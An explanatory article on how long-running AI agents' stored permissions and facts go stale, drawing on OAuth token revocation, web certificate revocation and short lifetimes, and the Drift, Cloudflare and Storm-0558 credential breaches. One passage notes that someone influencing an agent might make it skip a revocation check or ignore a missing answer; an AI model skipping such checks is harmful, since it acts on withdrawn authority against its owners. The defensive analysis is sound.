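# Expiry, revocation and staleness of facts and permissions held by long-running AI agents

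## What it means for a fact or a permission to go out of date

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for someone using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. A long-running agent keeps acting across many steps or sessions, sometimes for months after the exchange that started it. It relies on things it learned earlier, such as a customer's address, a supplier's price or the owner's permission to issue refunds. Any of these can change while the agent is working, but the agent's own copy stays the same. Computer security and database researchers encountered versions of this problem long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

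### One refund and two kinds of time

An online shop uses an agent to answer customers. From 1 March, the agent may approve refunds. The shop's owner withdraws this permission effective 10 April, but the withdrawal doesn't enter the shop's records until 14 April. The agent pays a refund on 12 April.

The permission of 1 March is a *grant*, a recorded permission for a named party to do a named thing. *Expiry* is the end of a grant's or a fact's validity at a time or use count fixed in advance. If the owner had allowed refunds "until 31 March", the grant would have expired automatically on that day. *Revocation* is the ending of a grant by a decision made after it was issued and before it would have expired, which is what the owner did. Anyone who holds a copy of a grant can see from the copy when it expires, but has to learn of a revocation from another source.

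A stored copy of a fact or permission is *stale* when it no longer matches what is currently true or permitted. Either can go stale without the other. Suppose the agent still had its permission, but a colleague had already refunded the same customer that morning. The agent's grant would be current, but its information about the order would be stale. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), a paper on the software that runs agents, treats the two as separate conditions. In its design, each grant carries both a permission version and the version of the thing to be acted on. The component that sends out tool calls must refuse a call if someone has withdrawn that permission version or if the thing's version has since changed.

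Two periods of time attach to the refund permission. Its *valid time*, the period during which it held in the world, ran from 1 March to 10 April. Its *recorded time* is the period during which a system stored it as true; databases call this transaction time. From 1 March to 14 April the shop's system stored a permission with no end. After that it stored one that had ended on 10 April. The same question therefore gets different answers on different days:

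| Day of the look-up | Permission as stored | May the agent pay a refund on 12 April? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | From 1 March, no end date | Yes |
| 15 April | From 1 March until 10 April | No |

Someone who reviews the payment in May has to settle whether the agent had permission and whether it could have known that it didn't. The first question depends on valid time, and the agent did not have permission. The second depends on recorded time, and the agent could not have learned from the shop's records on 12 April that it lacked permission. The first answer bears on whether the shop should try to recover the money, and the second on whether to fix the agent or the four-day delay in the paperwork. If the agent had paid on 16 April instead, it would still have lacked permission, but the records would have shown it.

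Whether anyone "could have known" also depends on when the owner decided. If she decided on 9 April and a clerk was slow to enter it, the information existed on the 12th, but outside the system. If she decided on the 14th and backdated the withdrawal, nobody could have known, and the shop's own rules determine whether the refund counts as unauthorised. Some databases record a third date, the decision time, to tell these cases apart. The rest of this example assumes the clerk was slow. Web certificates have a similar gap between dates. In *2.5.29.24*, a registry entry for one field of a certificate revocation list, Onions (1997) notes that the date of invalidity may be earlier than the date the revocation was processed.

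A reviewer can separate the two questions only if the system kept enough records at the time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on what they retain from earlier sessions, uses the term temporal accountability for the principle that a system's records should show which facts it held at a given moment and why it acted on them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes implementing part of this by storing with each operation the version of the grant that authorised it and checking whether anyone has revoked that version.

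### Why agents hold copies

Copying information is built into how agents work. A language model takes into account only the text in its context window, the limited stretch of text it receives for one call, so any current fact it uses is already a copy of something kept elsewhere. A permission stated at the third step of a task may still be in that window at the three-hundredth. An agent would have far less trouble with staleness if it looked everything up at the moment of use.

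The context window's contents are lost when the call ends, so agent software also stores notes, summaries and files as memory that it can retrieve in later sessions. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because it ranks higher in retrieval. Many systems also save approvals so that they don't ask the same person the same question twice. To act on an outside service, an agent usually needs a credential, which it keeps and reuses. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares managing these credentials to cache coherence, the problem of keeping several copies of one piece of computer memory consistent. In this comparison, the agent's credential is a copy that can become out of date when the original changes.

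### Tokens

The commonest such credential is the access token. Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, the standard behind many of the screens on which people let one application use their account in another, defines it as a string representing an authorisation issued to a program. It covers specific actions for a specific duration. In the shop's case the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The owner approves the agent's access to the payment service.
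2. An authorisation server, which manages permissions for that service, issues an access token and, optionally, a refresh token.
3. The agent presents the access token with every request, and the payment service validates it.
4. Once the access token has expired, the service returns an error.
5. The agent sends the refresh token to the authorisation server, which validates it and issues a new access token.

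The refresh token goes only to the authorisation server, so the issuer can review the permission at each refresh and decline to renew it.

How the token is built determines what happens between refreshes. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two designs. A token can be a handle that refers to authorisation data kept on the authorisation server, so the payment service must contact that server each time it receives the token. Or the token can be self-contained, with the permission written inside it under a digital signature, so the service can decide alone. Self-contained tokens are quicker to use but harder to revoke. A valid signature shows where a statement came from and that it has not changed since, but not whether the issuer still stands by it (API Evangelist, 2026). A service that checks only the signature and the contents will therefore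 accept the token until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account behind it.

The *time-to-live* (TTL) of a copy is how long a system may use it before renewing or dropping it. Access tokens from Microsoft's identity service last one hour by default. The *exposure window* is the time, or the number of actions, between a revocation and the moment the old grant stops working everywhere. Without further measures, this window can last as long as the TTL. Microsoft warns that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to register that a user account has been deleted, because it waits for the existing token to expire. Revoking the refresh token does not necessarily stop existing access tokens from working. Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorisation servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens, and if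 a server cannot revoke access tokens, those already issued keep working for a while.

The refund agent's exposure window is about four days of slow paperwork plus at most one hour before its token expires. Cutting the token's life from one hour to five minutes would shorten that window of about 97 hours by 55 minutes.

### Four ways of learning that something has ended

A copy of a fact or permission can carry an expiry date, which the holder checks against the clock without needing to contact anyone. But somebody has to choose that date before knowing what will happen. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid at one point and becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work moves on. The paper notes that a token can outlast its task, or expire halfway through a task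 that is still legitimate. Shorter lifetimes reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes, called the approach a "blunt object", and found that it made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets services reject a token before it expires. When an administrator disables an account, for instance, the identity service sends an event to services such as Exchange and SharePoint, which then reject that account's tokens. The rejection prompts the client program to request a new token instead of reusing its saved one. Previously, clients reused a saved token until it expired. Microsoft aims for near-immediate effect but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes, and changes to a user's group membership can take up to a day.

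Notices work only if the issuer knows who holds copies and can reach them. They also tempt designers to set later expiry dates. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) says that tokens last up to 28 hours under Continuous Access Evaluation, compared with the normal 60 to 90 minutes, and cautions that the extension isn't necessarily good. Microsoft says security does not suffer, because events now trigger revocation. That seems right as long as the events arrive. If one is lost, the token stays valid until it expires, which is now much later than before.

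An agent, or the service it calls, can ask the issuer before each action whether a fact or permission still holds. This gives the freshest answer but adds a network exchange to every action. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares this check with tokens that last five minutes and judges the added delay acceptable in most cases because networks are widely available. When a person has to answer, each request takes some of their attention. Surapani and colleagues observe that too many requests for renewed approval lead to fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, which add another long-lived copy of the permission to the system.

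A validity check can also return no answer. A system *fails open* if it then proceeds, and *fails closed* if it refuses. If the authorisation server is down for twenty minutes, a refund agent that fails open may pay without permission, while one that fails closed keeps customers with legitimate claims waiting. One of the designs that Ding and colleagues review fails closed. It runs an action only if it can construct a current authority for that action, and halts execution whenever that authority is undefined.

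An agent may also infer from other evidence that a permission has gone out of date. On 11 April, for example, it might read a staff message saying that all refunds now go through the accounts team. This seems to conflict with its permission to handle refunds, although nobody has sent it a revocation. Language models can in principle detect such conflicts, which older access-control software could not, but they do so unreliably, and a message may be mistaken or forged. The agent should probably treat the inference as a reason to stop and ask.

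These four methods would have worked differently for the refund of 12 April. An expiry date would have helped only if the owner had chosen one before the 12th. Frequent renewal would not have helped, because until the 14th the authorisation server would have renewed the token from a record that was wrong. That record would also have triggered no notice, and a query against it would have returned "yes". Only the staff message, or a question put to the owner herself, could have stopped the payment. By the 16th any of the first three methods could have worked, if the expiry date was early enough or the notice got through.

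### How little research on agents concerns ending a permission

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents and related systems by what they do with stored state. One of their six categories is authority, meaning who or what permits a stored item to influence an action. It was the rarest, covered by 72 works, or about one in six, while 160 dealt with whether an item can be revised and 153 with where it came from. When the works were counted by activity, far more concerned retrieving stored items (269) than forgetting them (66) or undoing decisions that rested on bad ones (27).

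The survey reports mechanisms to grant and check permissions but "almost none" to revoke them dynamically, age them out, or audit whether an action rested on an authority that was current at the time. This is a reading of the literature, with no separate count behind it. The survey's figures are scoping estimates, and two coders agreed only moderately well on the categories (0.74 on a blind sample of 236 works). However, most of the search rounds looked for work on authority, deletion and rollback, so the survey likely overstates how common such work is.

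One could defend the shortage on the grounds that many agents serve one trusting user and a wrong preference can simply be overwritten. Ding and colleagues accept this for state that is truly disposable. They criticise only the handling of state that an agent both retains and uses for something consequential, such as a refund agent's permission. The survey's numbers also have limited reach, because all but fourteen of the 435 works date from 2023 or later and so the survey barely covers older engineering work on revocation, such as that for web certificates.

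## Web certificates: from checking revocation to short lifetimes

When a browser opens a secure connection to an online shop, the shop's server presents a certificate, a small signed file that ties the shop's domain name to a cryptographic key. The server proves that it holds the private half of the key, and the browser then treats it as the shop. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a domain, signs the certificate. Authorities and browser makers have worked for more than twenty-five years on how to revoke a certificate before it expires. Browsers have now largely stopped asking the authority, when they connect, whether a certificate is still valid.

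### What a certificate attests and how it becomes false

Before it signs, the authority usually sends the applicant a random value. The applicant publishes the value on the website or in the domain's DNS records (DNS is the internet's directory of names), and the authority looks for it there. The certificate thus attests that a certain key belonged to whoever controlled the domain when the authority checked. Two dates in the file mark the start and end of its validity. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, describe the result as a cache entry for the link between name and key. (TLS is the protocol that secures web connections.)

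The link can break in several ways while the certificate remains valid. The shop may sell its domain or let it lapse but keep the key. It may leave a hosting company that created and stored its key. Or someone may steal the key. In each case, an outsider holds the key and can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, if they can also intercept or redirect visitors' traffic.

Ma and colleagues compared five billion certificates with records of domain registrations, DNS changes and revocations to count how often this happened:

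| What changed | Period measured | New domains affected per day | Median time the certificate stayed valid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone registered the domain anew | 2013–2021 | 1,214 | 90 days |
| The site left Cloudflare, which held its key | August–October 2022 | 7,722 | 300 days |
| The key was reported compromised | October 2021–May 2023 | 347 | 398 days |

These figures are lower bounds because the method misses domains sold without a new registration and covers only one of the companies that hold keys for their customers. A single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy accounts for over 65% of the certificates with compromised keys. The data also can't show whether anyone used an outdated certificate in an attack. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners, about 1% were linked to malware or phishing while the former owner still controlled a valid certificate.

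In a small experiment, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025, *Managed TLS Under Migration*) set up test domains on four hosting platforms, moved them elsewhere and kept connecting to the old servers. All four platforms continued to present the old certificate until it expired, and none revoked it.

*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) followed 23.6 million newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026. It examined 675,000 certificates that had outlived their domain's registration and had since expired or been revoked. They stayed valid for a median of 75 days after the registration ended, and certificate authorities revoked only 4.3% of them. Most probably did little harm, because nobody had taken over the domain. But 33,000 were still valid when someone registered the name again, and almost nine in ten of those were never revoked. Servers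 went on presenting 7,300 of the 33,000, for a median of 49 days.

### Lists, queries and stapled answers

A revocation list is the oldest way to announce that a certificate has ended early. The authority regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of all unexpired certificates it has revoked. A browser finds the list's address in the certificate, downloads the list, checks its signature and dates, and looks for the certificate's serial number. The authority learns very little about which site the user is visiting, because one list covers many sites.

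The drawback of revocation lists is their size. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a list that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt published on 22 April 2026. It had 1,562 entries, and a browser would have had to download them all to check one certificate. The roughly 3,000 active lists total 300 MB, according to *CRLite*, a post by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. A downloaded list is also a copy with its own TTL. The next edition of the April list was due on 1 May, so a browser could miss a new revocation for nine days.

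The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardised in 1999, lets the browser check a single certificate by sending its serial number to the authority, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The browser doesn't have to download a full list of revoked certificates, but the check delays the page. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on ImperialViolet, the blog of Google's Adam Langley, put the median successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. The query also reveals to the authority which internet address is visiting which site. Queries usually travel unencrypted, so anyone watching the network can see this too.

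An OCSP response may still be out of date. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, surveyed several popular certificate authorities and found that they prepared responses in advance and kept them valid for about seven days. Industry rules allowed up to ten.

With stapling, the website's server, rather than the visitor's browser, fetches the signed answer from the authority and sends it to each browser with the certificate. The authority no longer learns who is visiting, the browser saves a round trip, and the server can reuse one answer for every visitor until it expires. The weakness is that whoever presents the certificate also supplies the evidence of its status, so an impostor with a stolen key can leave the answer out or attach a "good" one saved from before the revocation.

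An extension called Must-Staple was meant to prevent the first trick. It marks a certificate as one that browsers should refuse if no answer is attached. Firefox supported the extension, but Chrome and Safari never did. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024), by the head of the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, says that the extension also failed because popular web servers handled stapling in ways that created a serious risk of downtime.

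### Why browsers failed open

When the authority didn't answer, browsers that used OCSP generally failed open, meaning they accepted the certificate. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives three reasons. Connections to the authority sometimes fail even when there is no attack, so failing closed, or rejecting the certificate, would add to the random errors that users see. Hotel and airport networks often require users to log in on a secure page and block all other traffic until they do, including traffic to the authority, so a browser that failed closed could never reach the login page. And if every browser failed closed, an attacker could take down a large part of the web by flooding one authority with traffic.

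These reasons hold for ordinary failures but not for attacks. Langley compared the OCSP check to a seat belt "that snaps when you crash". A revoked certificate is useful only to someone who can already intercept the victim's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point, and that person can nearly always block the OCSP query. The browser then gets no answer, fails open and accepts the certificate.

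An attacker close to the website's servers, or one who has hijacked its DNS records, may be unable to block the visitor's revocation query. He can instead staple an old "good" answer, which may remain valid after the hijacking ends. He can also apply for new certificates, because his control of the site would let him pass the authority's check. If the owner gets one revoked, the attacker can apply to another authority.

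Langley makes an exception for signed programs. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program with a stolen signature doesn't usually control the victim's network. A check that fails open still helps there, because the attacker would also need control of the network to block it, which is harder to get. So the danger of failing open depends on whether the party who benefits from a missing answer can also block the answer.

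One objection is that this argument concerns only what an attacker could do. Ristić remarks that one hardly hears of attacks with stolen keys and certificates. The threat may be small, or attackers may have easier methods. Langley noted in 2014 that someone who can intercept traffic could attack most sites by removing the encryption. Either way, the checks added delay and reduced privacy on every visit, and they failed in the situation they were built for. Chrome stopped making them by default in 2012.

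### Sending revocations to the browser in advance

Chrome replaced online revocation checks with a list of revoked certificates that Google compiles and delivers through the browser's update system. The browser checks each certificate against the list locally, so the check doesn't reveal to outsiders which sites it visits or depend on a server's response. An attacker can still block updates to the list, but must keep blocking them from the time the certificate is revoked.

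Google keeps the list small by including only some revocations. Mozilla counts about 35,000 in recent editions, or about 1% of the roughly four million in total. The original plan was to send the important revocations and omit administrative ones, such as those for certificates that a site has merely replaced. But about half of all revocations have no stated reason, and Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably tell the two kinds apart.

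Mozilla's system, CRLite, includes every revoked certificate that appears in the public logs of issued certificates. It compresses the set into a form that can be used only to check whether a given certificate belongs to it. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025), the paper behind the current version, reports that the full set fits into 6.7 MB and that updates covering six hours average 26.8 kB. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kB a day, half as much as Chrome's partial list requires. As Mozilla moved users from OCSP to CRLite, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. CRLite has been on for all desktop users since Firefox 137.

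This largely answers the old complaint that browsers cannot check revocation quickly and privately. But CRLite can't help with the many outdated certificates that no one revokes, and most software that makes secure connections isn't a browser. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, 2024), a presentation to the industry's rule-making body, lists curl, OpenSSL, API libraries, email servers and messaging clients among the programs that do little or no revocation checking.

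### The turn to short lifetimes

Langley had proposed another solution in 2011, in a post that APNIC quotes. He suggested that certificates last only a few days and that servers fetch new ones automatically. "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate," he wrote, "just stop renewing it." At the time, certificates typically lasted a year or more and most operators renewed them by hand. Let's Encrypt, which launched in 2015, issued free certificates that lasted 90 days. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to encourage automation and long enough to allow manual renewal.

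Let's Encrypt was answering about 340 billion OCSP requests a month by early 2025, and it turned the service off on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt didn't keep records of who visited which site, but it could have retained them by accident, or a government could have compelled it to collect them. The second reason was the effort of running the service. Let's Encrypt had stopped putting OCSP addresses into new certificates more than 90 days before the shutdown, so all certificates with those addresses had expired by then. It now publishes revocations only as lists.

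Some Let's Encrypt certificates need no revocation service. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* announced certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. As Let's Encrypt (2025) had said in advance, these contain no address for OCSP or a revocation list, so a program that receives one has nowhere to check whether it has been revoked. Little is lost, because the certificate expires before a client holding the nine-day list from April would have had to fetch the next one. Site operators must choose these certificates, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* quotes Let's Encrypt as having no plan to make them the default.

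For everyone else, the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the maximum. In April 2025 it adopted ballot SC-081v3, which shortens, in stages, both the maximum lifetime of a certificate and the period during which an authority may reuse a check of who controls the domain to issue another certificate.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of a reused domain check |
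|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 (the stage now in force) | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The second limit matters because the two periods add up. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a check made 398 days earlier, so a browser might accept evidence that was 796 days old. If the domain had changed hands between the check and issuance, the certificate would have been wrong from the day it was issued. The current rules cut the maximum to 400 days, and the 2029 rules will cut it to 57. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026), which in July removed leftover references to the 398-day limits from a related set of rules, confirms that the cap on reuse is 200 days.

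CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes certificates as "representations of a point in time state of reality" and argues that their contents are more likely to have become false as time passes. More frequent checks therefore make the average certificate more reliable, whether or not anyone notices a particular change. The ballot treats revocation as a useful complement but calls relying on it alone "untenable", partly because it works only if several parties act. Certificate authorities don't always revoke problematic certificates in time, or at all, and status services can be slow or unreachable. The ballot describes the enforcement of expiry dates as "incredibly reliable". Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

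The measurements mostly support this reasoning. Ma and colleagues estimated that a 45-day limit on certificate lifetimes would have cut the total number of days on which outsiders held usable certificates by 90% to 98%, depending on what had changed. A 90-day limit would have cut it by 75% to 87%. But the 90-day limit would have prevented at most 56% of the cases that followed a change of owner, and about 1% of those with compromised keys. Key compromises tended to be discovered very early in a certificate's life, so a shorter lifetime would have ended the exposure sooner but rarely prevented it. The estimates assume that nobody would have renewed the certificates.

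### Objections to short lifetimes

APNIC doubts that the change achieves much. Its article argues that attacks now take minutes or hours, so 45 days is "pretty much the equivalent of 90 days", and even seven days may be no great improvement. This is largely right for stolen keys, but less persuasive for domains that change hands and sites that change hosts. In those cases the previous owner or host, who may still hold a working key, often has no plan to attack, and the risk grows with time. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues expect lifetimes of 45 to 47 days to halve both the number of outdated certificates at any one time and the median time they stay outdated. APNIC would prefer to put the keys into DNS, where copies typically last hours or days and the domain's owner publishes the current key directly.

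More renewals also mean more chances for a renewal to fail and take a site offline. Some programs renew after a fixed 60 days, which is too late for a 45-day certificate. Let's Encrypt is therefore shortening its default lifetime in steps, to 64 days from February 2027 and 45 days from February 2028 (*Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*). According to a reply in the forum thread *Why the intermediate jump to 64 day certs, why not go directly*, the first step gives operators of those 60-day programs more time. Let's Encrypt also recommends a feature that lets the certificate authority tell the site's software when to renew. Where that is missing, it suggests renewing about two thirds of the way through the lifetime and setting up alerts for renewals that don't happen.

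Frequent renewal also makes sites more dependent on their authority. A site that renews a 160-hour certificate at the two-thirds point has about 53 hours left if the authority is unavailable. With a 45-day certificate, it has 15 days. Langley replied that a six-hour outage would then cause no trouble, and only one lasting days would be a problem. If an OCSP check fails closed, visitors would lose access as soon as the authority stopped answering and their saved answers ran out. Expired certificates fail closed too, but the site has hours or days to fix the problem before any visitor notices. A site can also switch to another authority if its software is set up for that.

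The objection that short lifetimes burden people who renew by hand is harder to answer. In the forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, an operator complains about having to check every week whether renewal has broken down. Respondents call this renewal strategy "deeply flawed" and point out that six-day certificates are optional, but add that the strategy won't work under the 47-day limit either. Let's Encrypt advises against manual renewal. To make automation easier, it is working on a way to prove control of a domain through a DNS record that the operator sets up once and leaves in place.

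That helps only where the equipment can be automated. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* predicts that some old systems will have to be replaced or put behind a newer server, and that some companies will set up private certificate authorities instead. It also warns about the public logs that record every certificate, three of which had failed that month. The ballot responds to the general complaint that authorities already had to revoke certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances, so operators should always have been able to replace one within a day. It acknowledges that many could not.

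### What carries over to agents

Agents often call outside services through the same API libraries that ignore revocation. For those connections, the expiry date is probably the only limit on how long the agent accepts the service's certificate.

The ballot's separate limits also suit an agent's permissions. In the refund example, the authorisation server could issue a fresh one-hour token on 12 April even though the approval behind it dated from 1 March and was six weeks old. A system that records both dates can limit both the token's lifetime and the approval's age, and refuse to issue another token once the approval is too old. Without the limit on the approval's age, a short token lifetime can make the permission seem more current than it is.

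Automatic renewal can prolong a grant that should end. Ma and colleagues call automation a "double-edged sword" because an owner who renews a certificate by hand would probably stop when planning to sell the domain, whereas unattended software keeps renewing it. An agent that nobody uses any more could keep its access in the same way.

Other lessons from the web depend on its scale. Browsers stopped asking the issuer whether a certificate had been revoked because millions of strangers had to reach a third party over networks they didn't control. A company that runs both the agent and the service it calls has an easier task. Ristić thinks OCSP could survive in such private settings, even with a strict check every time. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, provides some evidence for checking at each use. It can check a domain's DNS record once, when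 the link is made, or every time the link is used. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the links checked only once had outlived the domain registration behind them. Among links checked at every use, more than 10,000 stopped working when their DNS records disappeared. An outdated link of this kind can last only as long as a saved DNS answer, typically minutes.

If an agent runs such a check itself, failing open carries the same risk as in the browser. Someone who has gained influence over the agent may be able to make it skip the check or ignore a missing answer. The service that receives the request is better placed to check, because the agent can't interfere with it as easily.

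The largest difference is that software can't renew a person's approval the way it renews a certificate. A certificate makes one narrow claim, which a program can retest at any hour by looking for a random value in a DNS record. No such test can establish whether the shop's owner still wants the agent to pay refunds. Software that extends her approval automatically only repeats her old decision, and if it asks her every six days, she will soon answer without thinking. Approvals therefore have to last long enough for a person to reconsider them properly, perhaps months for a routine permission. With approvals that long, a system can't drop revocation as Let's Encrypt did for its 160-hour certificates, and the owner needs a way to withdraw her approval that reaches every service still acting on it.

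## Three breaches through credentials that should have stopped working

A way to withdraw a permission helps only if someone uses it and every service then stops accepting the old grant. Microsoft failed to retire a key on the date it had set, and intruders used that key in 2023 to read government email. Later that year, Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, replaced thousands of exposed credentials but missed four. In 2025, thieves used access that hundreds of companies had given to a chat agent called Drift, before anyone had tried to revoke it.

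### Drift: tokens that nobody had tried to end

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, and its owner, Salesloft, sells sales software. Many customers used OAuth tokens like the refund agent's to connect Drift to Salesforce, a service where companies keep their customer records. Drift stored these tokens.

An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept code, between March and June 2025, according to Salesloft's findings as reported by Infosecurity Magazine (*Salesloft*). The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce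 Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse. At the time, Salesloft believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thief also held tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens. The thief had also searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these, so each customer had to find and replace its own.

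Salesloft, Salesforce or the customer could have revoked a token earlier. Most customers had no reason to, because Drift was still doing the job they had connected it for. Salesloft was best placed to notice the theft but, according to the security company Field Effect, didn't confirm the breach until 19 August.

At least one customer did have a reason. SpyCloud's *Security incident involving a third-party application* describes the security company as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift. The breach still exposed its customer-relationship data, and SpyCloud reports disconnecting the token after the incident. The permission had apparently lasted longer than the business relationship. An online shop that changes its chatbot supplier could make the same mistake, since cancelling a contract doesn't by itself revoke a token.

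Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, attributes the whole breach to credentials that kept working after they were no longer needed, and says that many of the tokens were months old. He works at Okta, which sells identity products. Larsen and colleagues don't say when the tokens were issued. Kolhe's reading fits SpyCloud better than it fits a company still using Drift, whose token may have been old but was still needed. For that company, the failure was that nobody noticed the theft. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would have helped little, because the thief also had refresh tokens.

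The revocation cut Drift off from Salesforce for every customer, including those whose data the thief had not touched. Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace and, as Field Effect reports, disabled its own connections to all other Salesloft products. Mandiant later found no data theft from the main Salesloft platform, according to UpGuard. In early September Salesloft took Drift offline altogether for a security review, which disabled the chatbots on customers' websites (BeyondMachines). Customers had to reconcile their data before Salesloft would turn the Salesforce link back on, presumably because some records had gone stale while the two systems were disconnected.

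### Cloudflare: four credentials left out of a mass replacement

On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare discovered an attack that it traced to Okta, which managed its employees' logins. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that a prompt response had contained it. The company set out to rotate all the credentials exposed in the breach by issuing new ones and disabling the old.

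Cloudflare missed one access token and three service accounts, which are accounts used by programs rather than people. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that "mistakenly it was believed they were unused." But two of them connected outside products to the system that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug reports. One of these, belonging to the planning tool Smartsheet, had administrator rights over the bug database. The third gave access to the company's source code, and the fourth to a separate cloud environment without customer data.

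The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, nearly four weeks after Cloudflare had discovered the first attack. By the next day the intruder was reading the wiki and bug reports, including pages about rotating secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create another account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare removed the first. The intruder later viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server the intruder could access. Cloudflare found no sign of access to customer data or its global network.

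An automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November, after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. The team disabled that account 35 minutes later and found the invented employee's account 48 minutes after that. Disabling the stolen credential did not end the intruder's access, because the intruder had also used it to install remote-control software and stayed active until 10:44 the next morning.

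Cloudflare alone could have ended these grants in October, and it had already decided to. It left these credentials active because it thought they were unused, which was a poor reason, since disabling unused credentials breaks nothing. They were in fact in use, so disabling them would have interrupted the connected products, and someone would probably have noticed the mistake within days.

The omission led Cloudflare to rotate more than 5,000 production credentials and examine 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder. It also replaced equipment in a new data centre in Brazil, although the manufacturers had found nothing wrong with it. A large part of its technical staff worked on the response from 27 November to 5 January.

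### Microsoft: a key that outlived its retirement date

Microsoft's email service accepts any token signed with a key it trusts. Anyone who steals such a key can create new tokens, and revoking them one by one is useless while the service still trusts the key.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China obtained such a key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the key's history. Microsoft created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced keys for business accounts automatically, but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. It stopped replacing consumer keys entirely in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It intended to automate their replacement but had not done so by 2023, and the responsible teams received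 no alerts about the age of active keys.

*Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the key's certificate had expired on 4 April 2021. The key nonetheless stayed on Microsoft's published list of accepted keys until some time between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Unlike browsers, the services that relied on the list evidently did not enforce the expiry date.

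Storm-0558 began reading email with forged tokens on 15 May 2023. The US State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes a month later and told Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first assumed that someone was stealing genuine tokens from users' devices, and did not discover that the tokens were forged until 26 June. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the company blocked tokens signed with the key in its web email service on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the remaining consumer use on 3 July. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Microsoft's dates seem more likely, since the Board also says that the company identified the key's role on 26 June.

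The group reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could enter business email accounts because a second error made some services accept a consumer key for them. But the Board concludes that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys manually, finished automating the process and set up alerts for ageing keys.

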